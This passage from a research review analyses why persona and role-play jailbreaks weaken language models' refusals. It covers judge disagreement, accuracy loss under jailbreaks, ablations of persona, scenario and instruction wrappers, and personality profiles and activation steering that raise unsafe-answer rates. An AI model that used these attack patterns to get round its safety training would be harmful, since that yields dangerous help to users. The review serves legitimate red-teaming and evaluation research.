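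Franco doesn't report the role-play template separately, but these totals show roughly how high its success rate could be. Each template accounts for a sixth of the attempts, or 7,826. Even if all the confirmed successes came from role play, its success rate would be 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. The true rates could be slightly higher, because the judges saw only answers that an earlier automatic check had flagged. Still, old-style persona prompts rarely work on these two models.

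Some persona prompts may still succeed. Another family of attacks rephrased each request once using human persuasion techniques, and Franco lists role play among them. These attacks succeeded on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.42% to Fable 5 and 7.63% to the newer Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when a request could plausibly have a professional purpose, such as writing a violent scene for a novel or researching coercion. A professional persona supplies the same sort of purpose. However, Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the increase.

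OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card (the safety report published with a model), OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks. OpenAI does not separate persona prompts from other attacks in either statement.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's test requests, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Both results can be true because FAR.AI counted only harmful help, and an attack can get some of that without reaching the 75% threshold. OpenAI also runs separate programs that look for misuse, so a request can still fail even if the model doesn't refuse it.

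*SHAPE* (2026), a paper about educational chatbots, measured role play separately. Role play was generally a greater threat than four other attacks on models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Gemini 2.5 series, though psychological coercion also worked on several of these models. The setting was tutoring, so these results are weak evidence about requests for help with weapons or fraud.

None of these evaluations gives a success rate for persona prompts alone, on dangerous requests, against the newest models, though the companies may well have measured it. A published figure would still be hard to interpret, because a persona prompt can fail on a commercial model for reasons unrelated to the persona. For example, Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the persuasion and search attacks in Franco's tests, and an empty reply doesn't show whether the model would have played the character.

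### Why judges disagree

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that also applies to persona prompts. A model writing as a gleeful villain laughs at a harmful request, says it will help, and then outputs the words of the request chopped into pieces. The model stays in character and doesn't refuse, but its answer is useless. Two existing automatic judges scored it as a complete success.

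Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 harmful requests and a judge that scores each answer as follows:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is on five-point scales, and the formula rescales each rating to between 0 and 1. A refusal and the villain's nonsensical answer both score 0. An answer that is fully specific (1) but half convincing (0.5) scores 0.75.

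To check the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge overrated the answers by an average of 0.012. A check for refusal phrases overrated them by 0.484, and PICT, the judging prompt that Shah and colleagues had used, overrated them by 0.232.

This appears to contradict Shah and colleagues, who checked 300 of their answers by hand and concluded that PICT flagged too few. About 91% of the answers it flagged were harmful, but it missed roughly a third of the harmful ones, so they treated their success rates as lower bounds. However, the two checks used different answers and different standards. Shah and colleagues asked whether an answer contained harmful content, while Souly and colleagues asked how much it would help someone with a harmful aim. A sexist monologue, for example, contains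 harmful content but doesn't help anyone act on a harmful aim. The 42.5% may therefore underestimate how often the answers were offensive and overestimate how often they would help someone do harm.

Judges can disagree even within one study. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests without a persona, the classifier counted 92.8% of GPT-4o-mini's answers as refusals, while the other judge counted 47.9% as harmful. At least 40.7% of the answers must have been counted as both. An answer can be both, because a model sometimes opens with a refusal and then helps anyway. Franco read a random sample of confirmed successes against Fable 5.1, and around a fifth began by refusing, warning or taking an educational tone before supplying what was requested. But the average harm rating in Zhang and colleagues' test was only 1.59 out of 5, which is low if nearly half of the answers were helpful.

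Fiction seems especially hard to judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack that puts the request inside a science-fiction story with several characters. A check for refusal phrases gave this attack a success rate of 66% across three models. A judge using the StrongREJECT criteria gave it 37.3%, and a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers gave it zero. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent ratings of the individual answers, so they couldn't establish which method was most accurate.

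Using several judges helps, but the measured success rate still depends on how many of them must agree. Franco's five judges rated the same 6,840 answers, and the strictest found 20.0% harmful while the most lenient found 66.5%. On the persuasion and search attacks, Opus 4.8's success rate is 10.39% if one judge is enough and 1.37% if all five must agree. Fable 5 ranks as the most robust of the three models under every agreement rule, but the order of the other two changes.

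Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used three automatic scores and compared the results with 600 human labels. The scores counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. Their success counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least by their own standard of success.

Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times without any jailbreak. The StrongREJECT-style judge rated at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests, while the researchers' own informal reading put the share at 42%. A study that keeps the best of many answers to a persona prompt should therefore also send the request without the persona just as many times. Otherwise it might credit the persona with harmful answers the model would have given anyway.

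### Convincing answers and correct ones

StrongREJECT's judge scores how convincing an answer is, not whether its facts are right, although Souly and colleagues chose requests whose answers a person could look up within an hour. If the gossipy usher described the final scene shot by shot but named the wrong killer, a judge who hadn't seen the film might still give him full marks, because his answer is specific and convincing.

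Some judges also lower their ratings only slightly when an answer contains mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate ordinary answers from 1 to 10. The models were told to put correctness first and compare each answer with a good reference answer. When the answers contained deliberate reasoning errors, Qwen3-8B's average rating fell from 8.33 to 3.80, but Llama 2's fell only from 7.88 to 6.76. Llama 2 and Vicuna also gave slightly higher ratings to answers padded with extra words. This study tested general answer quality and used weaker judges than most recent jailbreak studies, but it is a reason not to assume that a detailed answer is correct.

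Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that any change in its scores would reflect ability rather than willingness. They also applied the same jailbreaks to GPT-4o on harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers.

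Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more directly. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get the answers. Because the questions had known answers, they could check accuracy exactly. The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

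The second accuracy counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems right. An attack that used a second model to keep rewriting the prompt had a tax of 91%, which works out to an accuracy of roughly 8%. Other attacks, including a plain instruction to answer the forbidden questions, barely reduced accuracy. The researchers could tell little about whether an attack's answers were right from how often it got answers.

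They also reworded mathematics problems to be about crimes and gave them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused most of them. Two rewriting attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy was up to 26% lower than on problems reworded to be about harmless things like unicorns and potions. In one case, the model correctly worked out that a worker moving ordinary cargo earned 20 kilograms more than a colleague. When the cargo was changed to contraband, the jailbroken model wrote out every step but answered 7, which anyone judging by detail alone would have counted as a success.

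The jailbreak tax was about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion, so Nikolić and colleagues concluded that greater capability didn't reduce it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite with stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using multiple-choice science questions. The average loss fell from 33.1% of the original accuracy for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length. For role play and other jailbreaks that don't encode the text, the loss was below 10% for every model from Sonnet 4 upwards.

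The type of attack may explain part of the disagreement. The most damaging attacks in the earlier study used a model to rewrite the prompt, which can distort the question even when the instructions forbid it. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that left the question intact, though some encoded it, and many of the weaker models' losses came from failing to decode it. An ordinary persona prompt needs no decoding, so the newer figures are probably the better guide to how much one reduces the quality of a strong model's answers.

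Jailbreaks still cause some loss of performance. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning, and longer jailbreaks reduced performance more, even when they contained no code. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a selection of jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. Picking the right option from a list is also easier than writing a complete procedure in which every step has to be correct.

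FAR.AI's tests came closer to measuring complete answers. For each request, Timm and colleagues listed the harmful information a full answer should contain, and a successful answer had to include at least half of it. But they took the list from another jailbroken model's answers and did not check the successful answers for accuracy. Their human labellers required enough detail for an expert to assess an answer, but no expert did. Successful answers in these tests were therefore relevant and detailed, but might still be wrong or incomplete.

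If the imitation account is right, the choice of persona could affect accuracy as well as willingness, as it did in Andreas's example of the bowling ball and the leaf. A villain who is a chemist should know some chemistry, but a writer known only for agreeing and going into detail might give a detailed answer even if he doesn't know the correct one. The jailbreak-tax studies don't test this because they compare kinds of attack, not characters with different levels of knowledge.

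## Separating the persona from the scenario and the instructions

If persona prompts work through imitation, describing a willing character should raise harmful compliance even when the prompt contains no instructions about how to answer. We can't tell whether it does from the jailbreak prompts people share online, because they usually contain both a character description and instructions. *JailbreakLens* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing these prompts, sorts their sentences into eight types. In prompts based on playing a character, 208 of 530 sentences described the character, while 199 were instructions about what to do, what to include or leave out, or which rules to remember. Most of the rest set the scene.

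### Eight versions of each prompt

Chowdhury and colleagues made the best attempt to separate these parts. They wrote four wrappers and divided each into a persona (P), a scenario (S) and closing instructions (U). The themes were an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise (a drill in which security staff play the attackers) and a historical case study. Each persona was a professional with a document to write, and each scenario presented the request as something happening in that professional's setting.

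Each of the three parts can be present or absent, so every wrapper has 2³ = 8 versions, from the bare request to the complete wrapper. The researchers used the same request in all eight and did not reword or reorder the remaining parts.

They used 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and later added Qwen3-14B, also from Alibaba. The four models produced 58,496 answers in total. Judge models labelled the answers, using "other" for safe discussion, irrelevant text and fragments with too little detail to help anyone.

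For each harmful request, the researchers also wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. If a wrapper merely confuses a model, its answers to the harmless requests should get worse too.

The table gives the results for the first three models, with each model, benchmark and wrapper counting equally.

| Parts included | Harmful compliance | Refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
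| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona (P) | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario (S) | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions (U) | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| P and S | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| P and U | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| S and U | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| P, S and U | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

Alone, the persona raises harmful compliance by only 3.7 points (3.8 from the rounded rates in the table), compared with 5.4 for the scenario and 12.5 for the instructions. But it adds 31.2 points when the prompt already contains the scenario, 24.5 when it contains the instructions, and 14.4 when it contains both.

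Naming a professional and his assignment is not enough to make these models comply, which counts against the simplest version of the imitation prediction. The results also count against the idea that compliance comes entirely from explicit orders. The persona and scenario together, with no closing rules or output instructions, reached 50.5%, nearly twice the rate for the instructions alone.

The starting rate of 13.9% comes mostly from HarmBench. Without a wrapper, the three models gave harmful help on about 2% of AdvBench requests and 26% of HarmBench requests, so some HarmBench requests didn't need a jailbreak.

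Models refused about 24% of requests whether the prompt combined the persona with the scenario or the scenario with the instructions, but harmful compliance was 15 percentage points higher with the scenario and instructions. With the persona and scenario, a quarter of all answers neither refused nor helped. This fits the view of Zhang and colleagues that their persona prompts mainly stop a model from refusing explicitly. Getting a useful answer seems to depend more on telling the model what to produce.

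### Why the parts do more together

Adding each of the three parts to the bare request on its own raises harmful compliance by amounts that total about 22 points, while the complete wrapper raises it by 66. Most of the wrapper's effect therefore comes from interactions, where the effect of one part depends on which others are present.

Without the persona, the scenario adds 5.4 points to the bare request but 39.4 to a request that already has the instructions. This 34-point difference is the interaction between scenario and instructions. With the persona, the scenario adds about 33 points without the instructions and 29 with them, so the interaction nearly disappears. With Qwen3 included, Chowdhury and colleagues put the interaction at +35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 with it.

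A pattern like this can arise even if every part of the prompt has the same effect on the odds. Suppose the odds of a spoiler in the film club start at 1 to 1,000, and each of three additions to the prompt multiplies them by ten. The chance of a spoiler rises from 0.1% to 1%, then to 9%, then to 50%. This makes the first addition look useless and the last look decisive, even though all three multiply the odds equally. Further additions would eventually raise the chance by less, because it can't go above 100%.

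This is the same S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues found. On the imitation account, the curve appears because evidence about the writer adds up. The instruction-conflict account can explain it equally well, since each part of the prompt might add to the pressure to follow instructions until it outweighs the pressure to refuse. The interactions show that testing a persona alone can badly underestimate its effect, but they don't show why it works.

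The published rates also suggest that the persona, scenario and instructions don't act as independent pieces of evidence. If they did, adding the persona would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by about the same factor in every condition. Instead, it multiplies them by 1.3 for the bare request, 4.3 with the scenario, 2.9 with the instructions and 2.1 with both. This check is rough, because averaging over requests and models with very different starting odds can make a constant factor look variable.

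### Dividing the credit

The persona's contribution ranges from 4 to 31 points, so no single comparison can show how much of the complete wrapper's effect comes from the persona. A fairer method is to average what the persona adds across every possible order of adding the parts. Economists call this average the Shapley value. Machine-learning researchers use it to divide credit among data points or input features, and *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses it to identify the most useful attacks for training defences.

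Chowdhury and colleagues don't calculate Shapley values, so the figures here are new calculations from their published rates. The three parts (persona, scenario and instructions) can be added in six orders. The persona comes first in two, last in two, and second in two, once after the scenario and once after the instructions.

| When the persona is added | Number of orders | Change in harmful compliance |
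|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 17.7 − 13.9 = 3.8 |
| After the scenario only | 1 | 50.5 − 19.3 = 31.2 |
| After the instructions only | 1 | 50.9 − 26.4 = 24.5 |
| Last | 2 | 80.2 − 65.8 = 14.4 |

The persona's average contribution is therefore

(2 × 3.8 + 31.2 + 24.5 + 2 × 14.4) / 6 = 92.1 / 6 ≈ 15.4 points

The same calculation gives about 23.6 points for the scenario and 27.4 for the instructions. Apart from rounding, the three contributions add up to 66.3 points, the whole difference between the bare request and the complete wrapper. The persona accounts for a little under a quarter of that difference.

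If the calculation uses the fall in refusals instead, the persona accounts for 18.8 of the 73.6 points, the scenario for 31.7 and the instructions for 23.1. The scenario therefore reduces refusals the most, although the instructions add the most harmful help. The scenario may reduce refusals partly because it changes what the user appears to want. A request for help with an attack becomes a question about someone else's attempted attack, and models answer many such questions.

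These values are specific to the texts used. A longer or more vivid persona might have a higher value, and shorter instructions might have a lower one. All the personas here are professionals, not villains or agreeable writers.

### How reliable is the persona's share?

The persona's effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Across all four models, adding the persona to the scenario and instructions raised harmful compliance by 12.4 points (95% interval: 10.8 to 14.0). That interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of requests, but not for any mistakes the judges made in labelling the answers.

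The judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain, or about 16%. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated what would happen if every uncertain or "other" label were wrong in the worst possible way. The persona's effect, measured at 12.4 points, could then be anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3. The scenario's effect after the instructions, and the instructions' effect after the scenario, stayed positive under the same test. Errors this one-sided are unlikely, but no independent human check of the labels has ruled out smaller ones.

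Another set of results in the same paper gives a better reason for doubt. To prepare for experiments on the models' activations, the researchers ran two of the wrappers, military and red-team, on 258 AdvBench requests with a different judging setup. In the unaltered answers, adding the persona to the rest of the wrapper raised harmful compliance in three of the eight combinations of model and wrapper and lowered it in five.

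| Model | Military wrapper, without → with persona | Red-team wrapper, without → with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% → 89.9% | 71.7% → 82.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.9% → 79.5% | 82.9% → 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.3% → 86.8% | 92.6% → 88.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.0% → 82.6% | 96.9% → 90.7% |

The average change is almost zero. This may be partly because several rates were already above 90% without the persona, which left little room for an increase. But that doesn't explain why both Qwen models became less compliant. Perhaps a colonel writing a briefing gives less practical detail than a model with only a task to follow. So the scenario and instructions probably matter in these wrappers, but it is much less certain that the persona adds anything once both are there.

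When Llama received harmless requests with the red-team scenario and instructions, the judge rated only 14.3% of the answers as useful and 57.4% as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. It also classed 31.4% as harmful compliance. The judge saw the original request but not the wrapper. Since the wrapper includes a request for an account of an attack, some answers may have contained one regardless of the original request. Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell how much of the 31.4% is drift toward the wrapper's request and how much is the judge's mistakes. If it is drift, some of the harmful compliance in the main results may also be a response to the wrapper, rather than evidence that the model became more willing to answer the original request.

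All four models are small and open, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and are much easier to jailbreak than the best commercial models of 2026. The researchers cut off the first three models' answers at 256 tokens, so the judges saw a couple of hundred words at most, and a score of 80.2% doesn't mean that four in five answers were complete.

### Personas without a scenario or rules

Other studies have tested characters with less text around them. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight fictional characters to play, including HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. The system message described the character but contained no jailbreak. The researchers then asked the models questions from XSTest, which pairs dangerous questions with similar-looking safe ones, such as the safe question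 of how to kill a Python script.

At the start of a conversation, models playing a character refused fewer dangerous questions than models with no persona. A character description alone can therefore weaken refusals somewhat. The difference was smaller in larger models but remained in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Answers that weren't refusals were often harmless, though. When the researchers asked a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott about shooting a politician, it answered as if the question were about exposing the politician's failings. This looks like good imitation, since the character is dim enough to misunderstand, but it isn't a successful jailbreak. The study measured refusals and didn't separately measure harmful help.

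The models playing characters also refused more of the safe questions. Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager from the film Juno, declined to give Minnie Mouse's home address on the grounds that Juno wasn't anyone's personal assistant. Without a persona, Gemini explained that Minnie lives in cartoons. Juno's refusal is hard to explain as obedience overpowering safety training, but it is what one would expect from a model imitating Juno. However, the extra refusals across the study could also mean that unfamiliar prompts make models worse at telling safe questions from dangerous ones.

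Luz de Araujo and colleagues also continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. As the models gradually fell out of character, they refused more of the dangerous questions, even though the character description was still in the system message. This fits the imitation account, but it also fits an instruction-based explanation, because the models may have gradually stopped following the instruction to play the character.

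Personas can also reduce refusals in commercial models. *PersonaHate* (2026) used 100 personas to generate hate speech for research, with 3,400 prompts per model in each condition. Refusals fell from 96.2% to 29.5% in GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 100% to 87.7% in Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so these figures don't measure harmful compliance. Hate speech is also easy to imitate, like the xenophobia in Shah and colleagues' tests.

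A persona can also make a model refuse more often. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona increased refusals of attacks on the JailbreakBench benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. The imitation account predicts this, because a safety monitor would refuse. However, the paper's own explanation is closer to the instruction-conflict account. According to the paper, models learn during training to prioritize instructions at the start of the prompt, so the safety persona prevails over a later jailbreak.

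### Taking apart a prompt that works

Another approach is to remove one part of a successful jailbreak at a time. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) did this with the most successful of 448 prompts; that prompt casts the model as an amoral adviser. People labelled the answers, and anything other than a refusal counted as a success. All the requests in this test asked for misinformation.

Removing the statements about the adviser's immorality cut the success rate by almost half, and removing the statements that he never refuses had a similar effect. Shortening either set of statements instead of removing it lowered the success rate less. Removing the demand for detailed answers also had less effect on the success rate, but it made the most harmful answers noticeably less detailed. The later eight-way comparison suggests roughly the same pattern, in which some ingredients mainly prevent refusals and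 others make the answer more useful.

Changing the adviser's name hardly mattered. Changing his questioner's name from Niccolò Machiavelli to an ordinary one had a slightly larger effect. The researchers suggest that Machiavelli's name hints at indifference to morality. If so, the model responded to an implication about the conversation as well as to explicit orders. That would be weak evidence for imitation, although it comes from one prompt on models that are now old.

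The character description mattered more here than it did in Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers. An amoral adviser may be a better persona for jailbreaking than a respectable professional. But describing a character who ignores ethics and law also obviously implies how the model should answer, so removing his immorality removes something very close to an instruction.

Length is another possible explanation. In *Don't Listen To Me*, longer prompts succeeded more often, though the correlation between length and success rate was weak, at about 0.21. Adding or deleting a persona also changes the prompt's length, and neither experiment put neutral text of the same length in the persona's place.

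In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) looked for what successful prompts have in common without removing parts of them. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and recorded the activations of five small open models just before each model answered. They then trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether an attempt would succeed.

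The probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models, and at least 70% for the other two, on jailbreak methods included in their training data. Their average accuracy was usually below 70% on a method left out of that data, and many did worse than guessing. If every jailbreak worked by making the same kind of compliant writer more likely, one might expect the probes to transfer better. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of a prompt, though they note that a shared feature might exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

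The researchers could make harmful compliance more or less likely by using the probes to shift the models' activations, so the features aren't merely correlated with success. The most successful method differed between models. The amoral adviser succeeded more than 90% of the time on a Mistral model with no explicit safety training, while dictating the opening of the answer worked best on Qwen2.5-7B, at over 60%. This difference makes it unlikely that one explanation covers every jailbreak. The study doesn't show whether imitation explains the jailbreaks that use a persona, because it didn't vary the persona while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

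### When a description is also an order

Describing a persona as a writer who always answers in detail gives the model both a character to imitate and an instruction to follow, so both accounts predict that the persona will work. The same is true of a character who has no ethical limits or who never refuses a request. According to *JailbreakLens*, most character descriptions in common jailbreak prompts are of this kind.

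The three parts of the prompt in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment also overlap. The persona part includes an assignment, which implies that the model should produce something. The closing instructions mention simulation, so a little of the fiction remains even when the scenario is missing. The 15.4 points for the persona and the 27.4 points for the instructions therefore don't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of obedience.

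Instructions can also work through imitation. In ordinary text, a detailed list of requirements usually comes before something that meets them, because people write such lists for colleagues and contractors who will do the work. A model might follow the list because it predicts a cooperative writer. So even a large effect from the instructions wouldn't refute the imitation account unless other evidence ruled this explanation out.

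A cleaner test would use descriptions that never mention answering, refusing or rules. For the film club, one version might describe an usher who knows everyone's business and can't keep a secret, and the other an usher whom all the staff trust with their secrets. The two descriptions should be equally long and unusual, and should appear in the same part of the prompt, since position made a large difference for the evil confidant prompt.

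The test also needs a version that includes the gossipy usher's description but asks the model to answer as itself. If the model reveals the ending just as often, the description is affecting it even when it isn't playing the character, perhaps by making the prompt longer or stranger. Adding this instruction is better than deleting the description, because a deletion can leave the prompt incoherent, as *JailbreakLens* points out.

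The most informative test would give the model a character and instructions that conflict. One prompt would describe the gossip and tell the model to keep the ending secret, and another would describe the discreet usher and tell the model to reveal it. The usher should reveal more endings if the instructions determine the outcome, but the gossip should reveal more if the model is mainly imitating the character, since a convincing gossip would let the killer's name slip even when told not to. With real harmful requests, the judges would have to score concrete help without knowing which prompt produced it, and each character would need several wordings so that the result didn't depend on a single phrase.

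## Which personalities and writing styles weaken refusal

If a model imitates its persona, how often it complies should depend heavily on who the persona is. The eight-way comparison couldn't test this because all its personas were respectable professionals. *Persona Non Grata* tests it better by giving models 25 different personalities and changing little else in the prompt. Its results mostly suggest that an agreeable voice isn't what makes a persona prompt dangerous.

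### Twenty-five personalities

The researchers built their profiles from the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten profiles have one trait set high or low and the rest moderate, and another ten combine traits. Four represent the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), and the last is a neutral baseline.

Each system prompt described one profile in about 50 words, mostly adjectives. The sample descriptions in the paper never mention answering, refusing or rules. The models received about 380 harmful requests, on subjects from medical advice to violence, and a classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for some profiles.

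| Prompted profile | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral baseline | 3.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| High agreeableness | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 3.7 | 12.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| High conscientiousness | 5.4 | 19.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Low agreeableness | 11.3 | 20.8 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 47.0 |
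| "Calm manipulator" | 21.3 | 52.3 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Psychopathy | 27.6 | 53.3 | 38.3 | 48.3 |
| Average of all 24 personalities | 17.3 | 31.6 | 25.2 | 28.9 |

Making the persona careless instead of conscientious raises Llama's rate from 5.4% to 41.4%. The two descriptions are about equally long and unusual, and both include an instruction to express the traits consistently, so these features can't explain the 36-point difference. The profiles also rank similarly in all four models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. This is good evidence that a persona's traits matter, as the imitation account predicts.

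This doesn't rule out obedience, since a model told to be careless might obey by being careless about its rules. But to do that, the model has to work out how a careless person would treat a harmful request, which is most of what the imitation account claims. Llama also stayed in character while complying. When asked how to plagiarise without getting caught, it answered as the careless persona, questioning why anyone would want to, giving some vague tips and asking not to be quoted.

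Other results fit the imitation account less well. Every model gave more unsafe answers with the highly conscientious profile than with the baseline prompt, although imitating a scrupulous person should make a model refuse more. One reason may be that organised and thorough people aren't necessarily moral. Another may be that the baseline prompt calls the model a helpful AI assistant, while the others describe a person. Both Qwen models gave more unsafe answers with each of the 24 personalities than with the baseline, and Llama and Gemma did so with all but high agreeableness, so replacing the Assistant with almost any person may weaken refusals a little.

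The traits also don't combine in a simple way. In Gemma, a profile called "calm authority", with high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism, gave 47.8% unsafe answers, although the first two traits together gave 12.3% and low neuroticism alone gave 14.5%. The calm manipulator is only average in agreeableness and conscientiousness, yet it ranks among the worst profiles. Perhaps the full descriptions or the names conveyed more than the trait scores. Names can matter, since the Machiavellian and narcissistic profiles have identical trait scores but different labels, and their rates of unsafe answers differed by 4 to 12 points. The narcissistic profile had the higher rate in three models, and the Machiavellian profile had the higher rate in Gemma.

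If a model is imitating a character, it should also help most with the things that character would do. Llama gave more unsafe answers with the profile combining all three Dark Triad traits than with the careless profile only on manipulation (36.7% against 34.0%) and privacy (34.7% against 30.7%). Those categories fit a manipulative character, though the differences are small. On violence, the rate was 16.0% with the combined profile and 40.0% with the careless one, which is hard to explain if the model was imitating someone partly psychopathic.

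When the researchers added five harmless sample conversations in which the character showed its traits, the average rate fell from 17.3% to 5.9% in Llama, from 31.6% to 2.8% in Gemma, and by 3 to 6 points in the Qwen models. On the imitation account, one might expect a stronger effect, because the conversations give the model more evidence about the character.

The examples themselves may have encouraged safe behaviour. In a control on Llama with neutral examples and supposedly no persona, 2.8% of answers were unsafe, slightly below the 3.3% baseline. But some of the persona description may have remained in the control prompts. The researchers ran the control once for each of the 25 profiles, and the unsafe rate was 9.1% for the careless profile and 0.6% for the agreeable one. With no persona in the prompts, those rates should have been about the same.

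### Steering towards the same personalities

The researchers also produced the personalities by steering the model's activations. They found a direction for each trait from 200 pairs of sentences contrasting its two ends, and added it at eight layers. For a profile with several traits, they added one direction per trait.

In Llama, this sharply raised the rate for the safest personalities. For high conscientiousness combined with high agreeableness, the rate rose from 3.7% to 81.8%, the highest of any personality. For high agreeableness alone, it rose from 2.7% to 72.3%, while for low conscientiousness it fell from 41.4% to 29.5%.

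| Model | All personalities, prompted → steered | High agreeableness | High conscientiousness and agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% → 61.8% | 2.7% → 72.3% | 3.7% → 81.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% → 10.8% | 7.0% → 11.5% | 12.3% → 11.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% → 9.4% | 10.2% → 8.0% | 7.5% → 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% → 3.5% | 10.3% → 3.3% | 6.8% → 1.5% |

The researchers checked whether steering had simply imposed the persona more strongly than the prompt did. They collected answers to 50 everyday prompts and had another model rate how strongly the answers expressed the intended traits. Of the five steering strengths they tried, the one used in the main experiment came closest to matching the persona prompts. They also repeated the safety test on five profiles at different strengths. Even at a quarter of the usual strength, when only 11.3% of answers were unsafe, the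 profiles' ranking was nearly the reverse of their ranking under prompting (a correlation of −0.90).

These controls make it unlikely that excessive strength explains the reversal, but they don't show that an agreeable character caused the harm. Steering Llama towards high extraversion gave 48.0% unsafe answers, and steering it in the opposite direction gave 62.5%. Both ends of openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness also gave rates far above the baseline. The exception was high neuroticism, at 8.7%. Pushing Llama's activations in almost any of these directions seems to weaken its refusals. None of the controls steered in a random direction, which would have shown how much of the effect was related to personality.

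Llama's answers also support this. When the researchers steered the model to be conscientious and agreeable and asked the plagiarism question again, it called plagiarism a vital part of academic work and offered a list of strategies. The answer was coherent and helpful, but not what a conscientious person would say.

The paper's explanation is that some trait directions partly oppose the refusal direction. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. In Llama, the average similarity to the refusal direction was −0.16 for conscientiousness, −0.11 for agreeableness and +0.08 for neuroticism. Adding the conscientiousness and agreeableness directions would therefore reduce refusals slightly, whatever their effect on the persona. This can't be the whole explanation, because each of the five traits has the same sign in Qwen3.5-9B as in Llama,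 yet steering Qwen produced far fewer unsafe answers.

The reversal did not occur in every model. Gemma's rates stayed between 9.5% and 11.7% for every steered personality, close to its rate with the neutral prompt. In Qwen3.5-27B, the conscientious and agreeable profile was the safest. The researchers suggest that these models are robust to steering. But they matched the strength of steering to that of prompting only in Llama, so the steering may have been too weak to change the persona in the other models.

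Personas also weakened refusals in two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. With ten of the profiles in the prompt, 17.9% of answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 15.2% from QwQ-32B were unsafe. These figures include the prompts with sample conversations; descriptions alone gave 21.5% and 23.3%.

The DeepSeek model gave unsafe answers 60.0% of the time when steered towards high conscientiousness and agreeableness, compared with 28.8% for the neutral profile. QwQ's unsafe-answer rates averaged 9.3% and showed no clear reversal. Simple keyword counts suggested that QwQ's reasoning included more policy reminders and self-corrections, although it was shorter.

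### Agreeable people can still refuse

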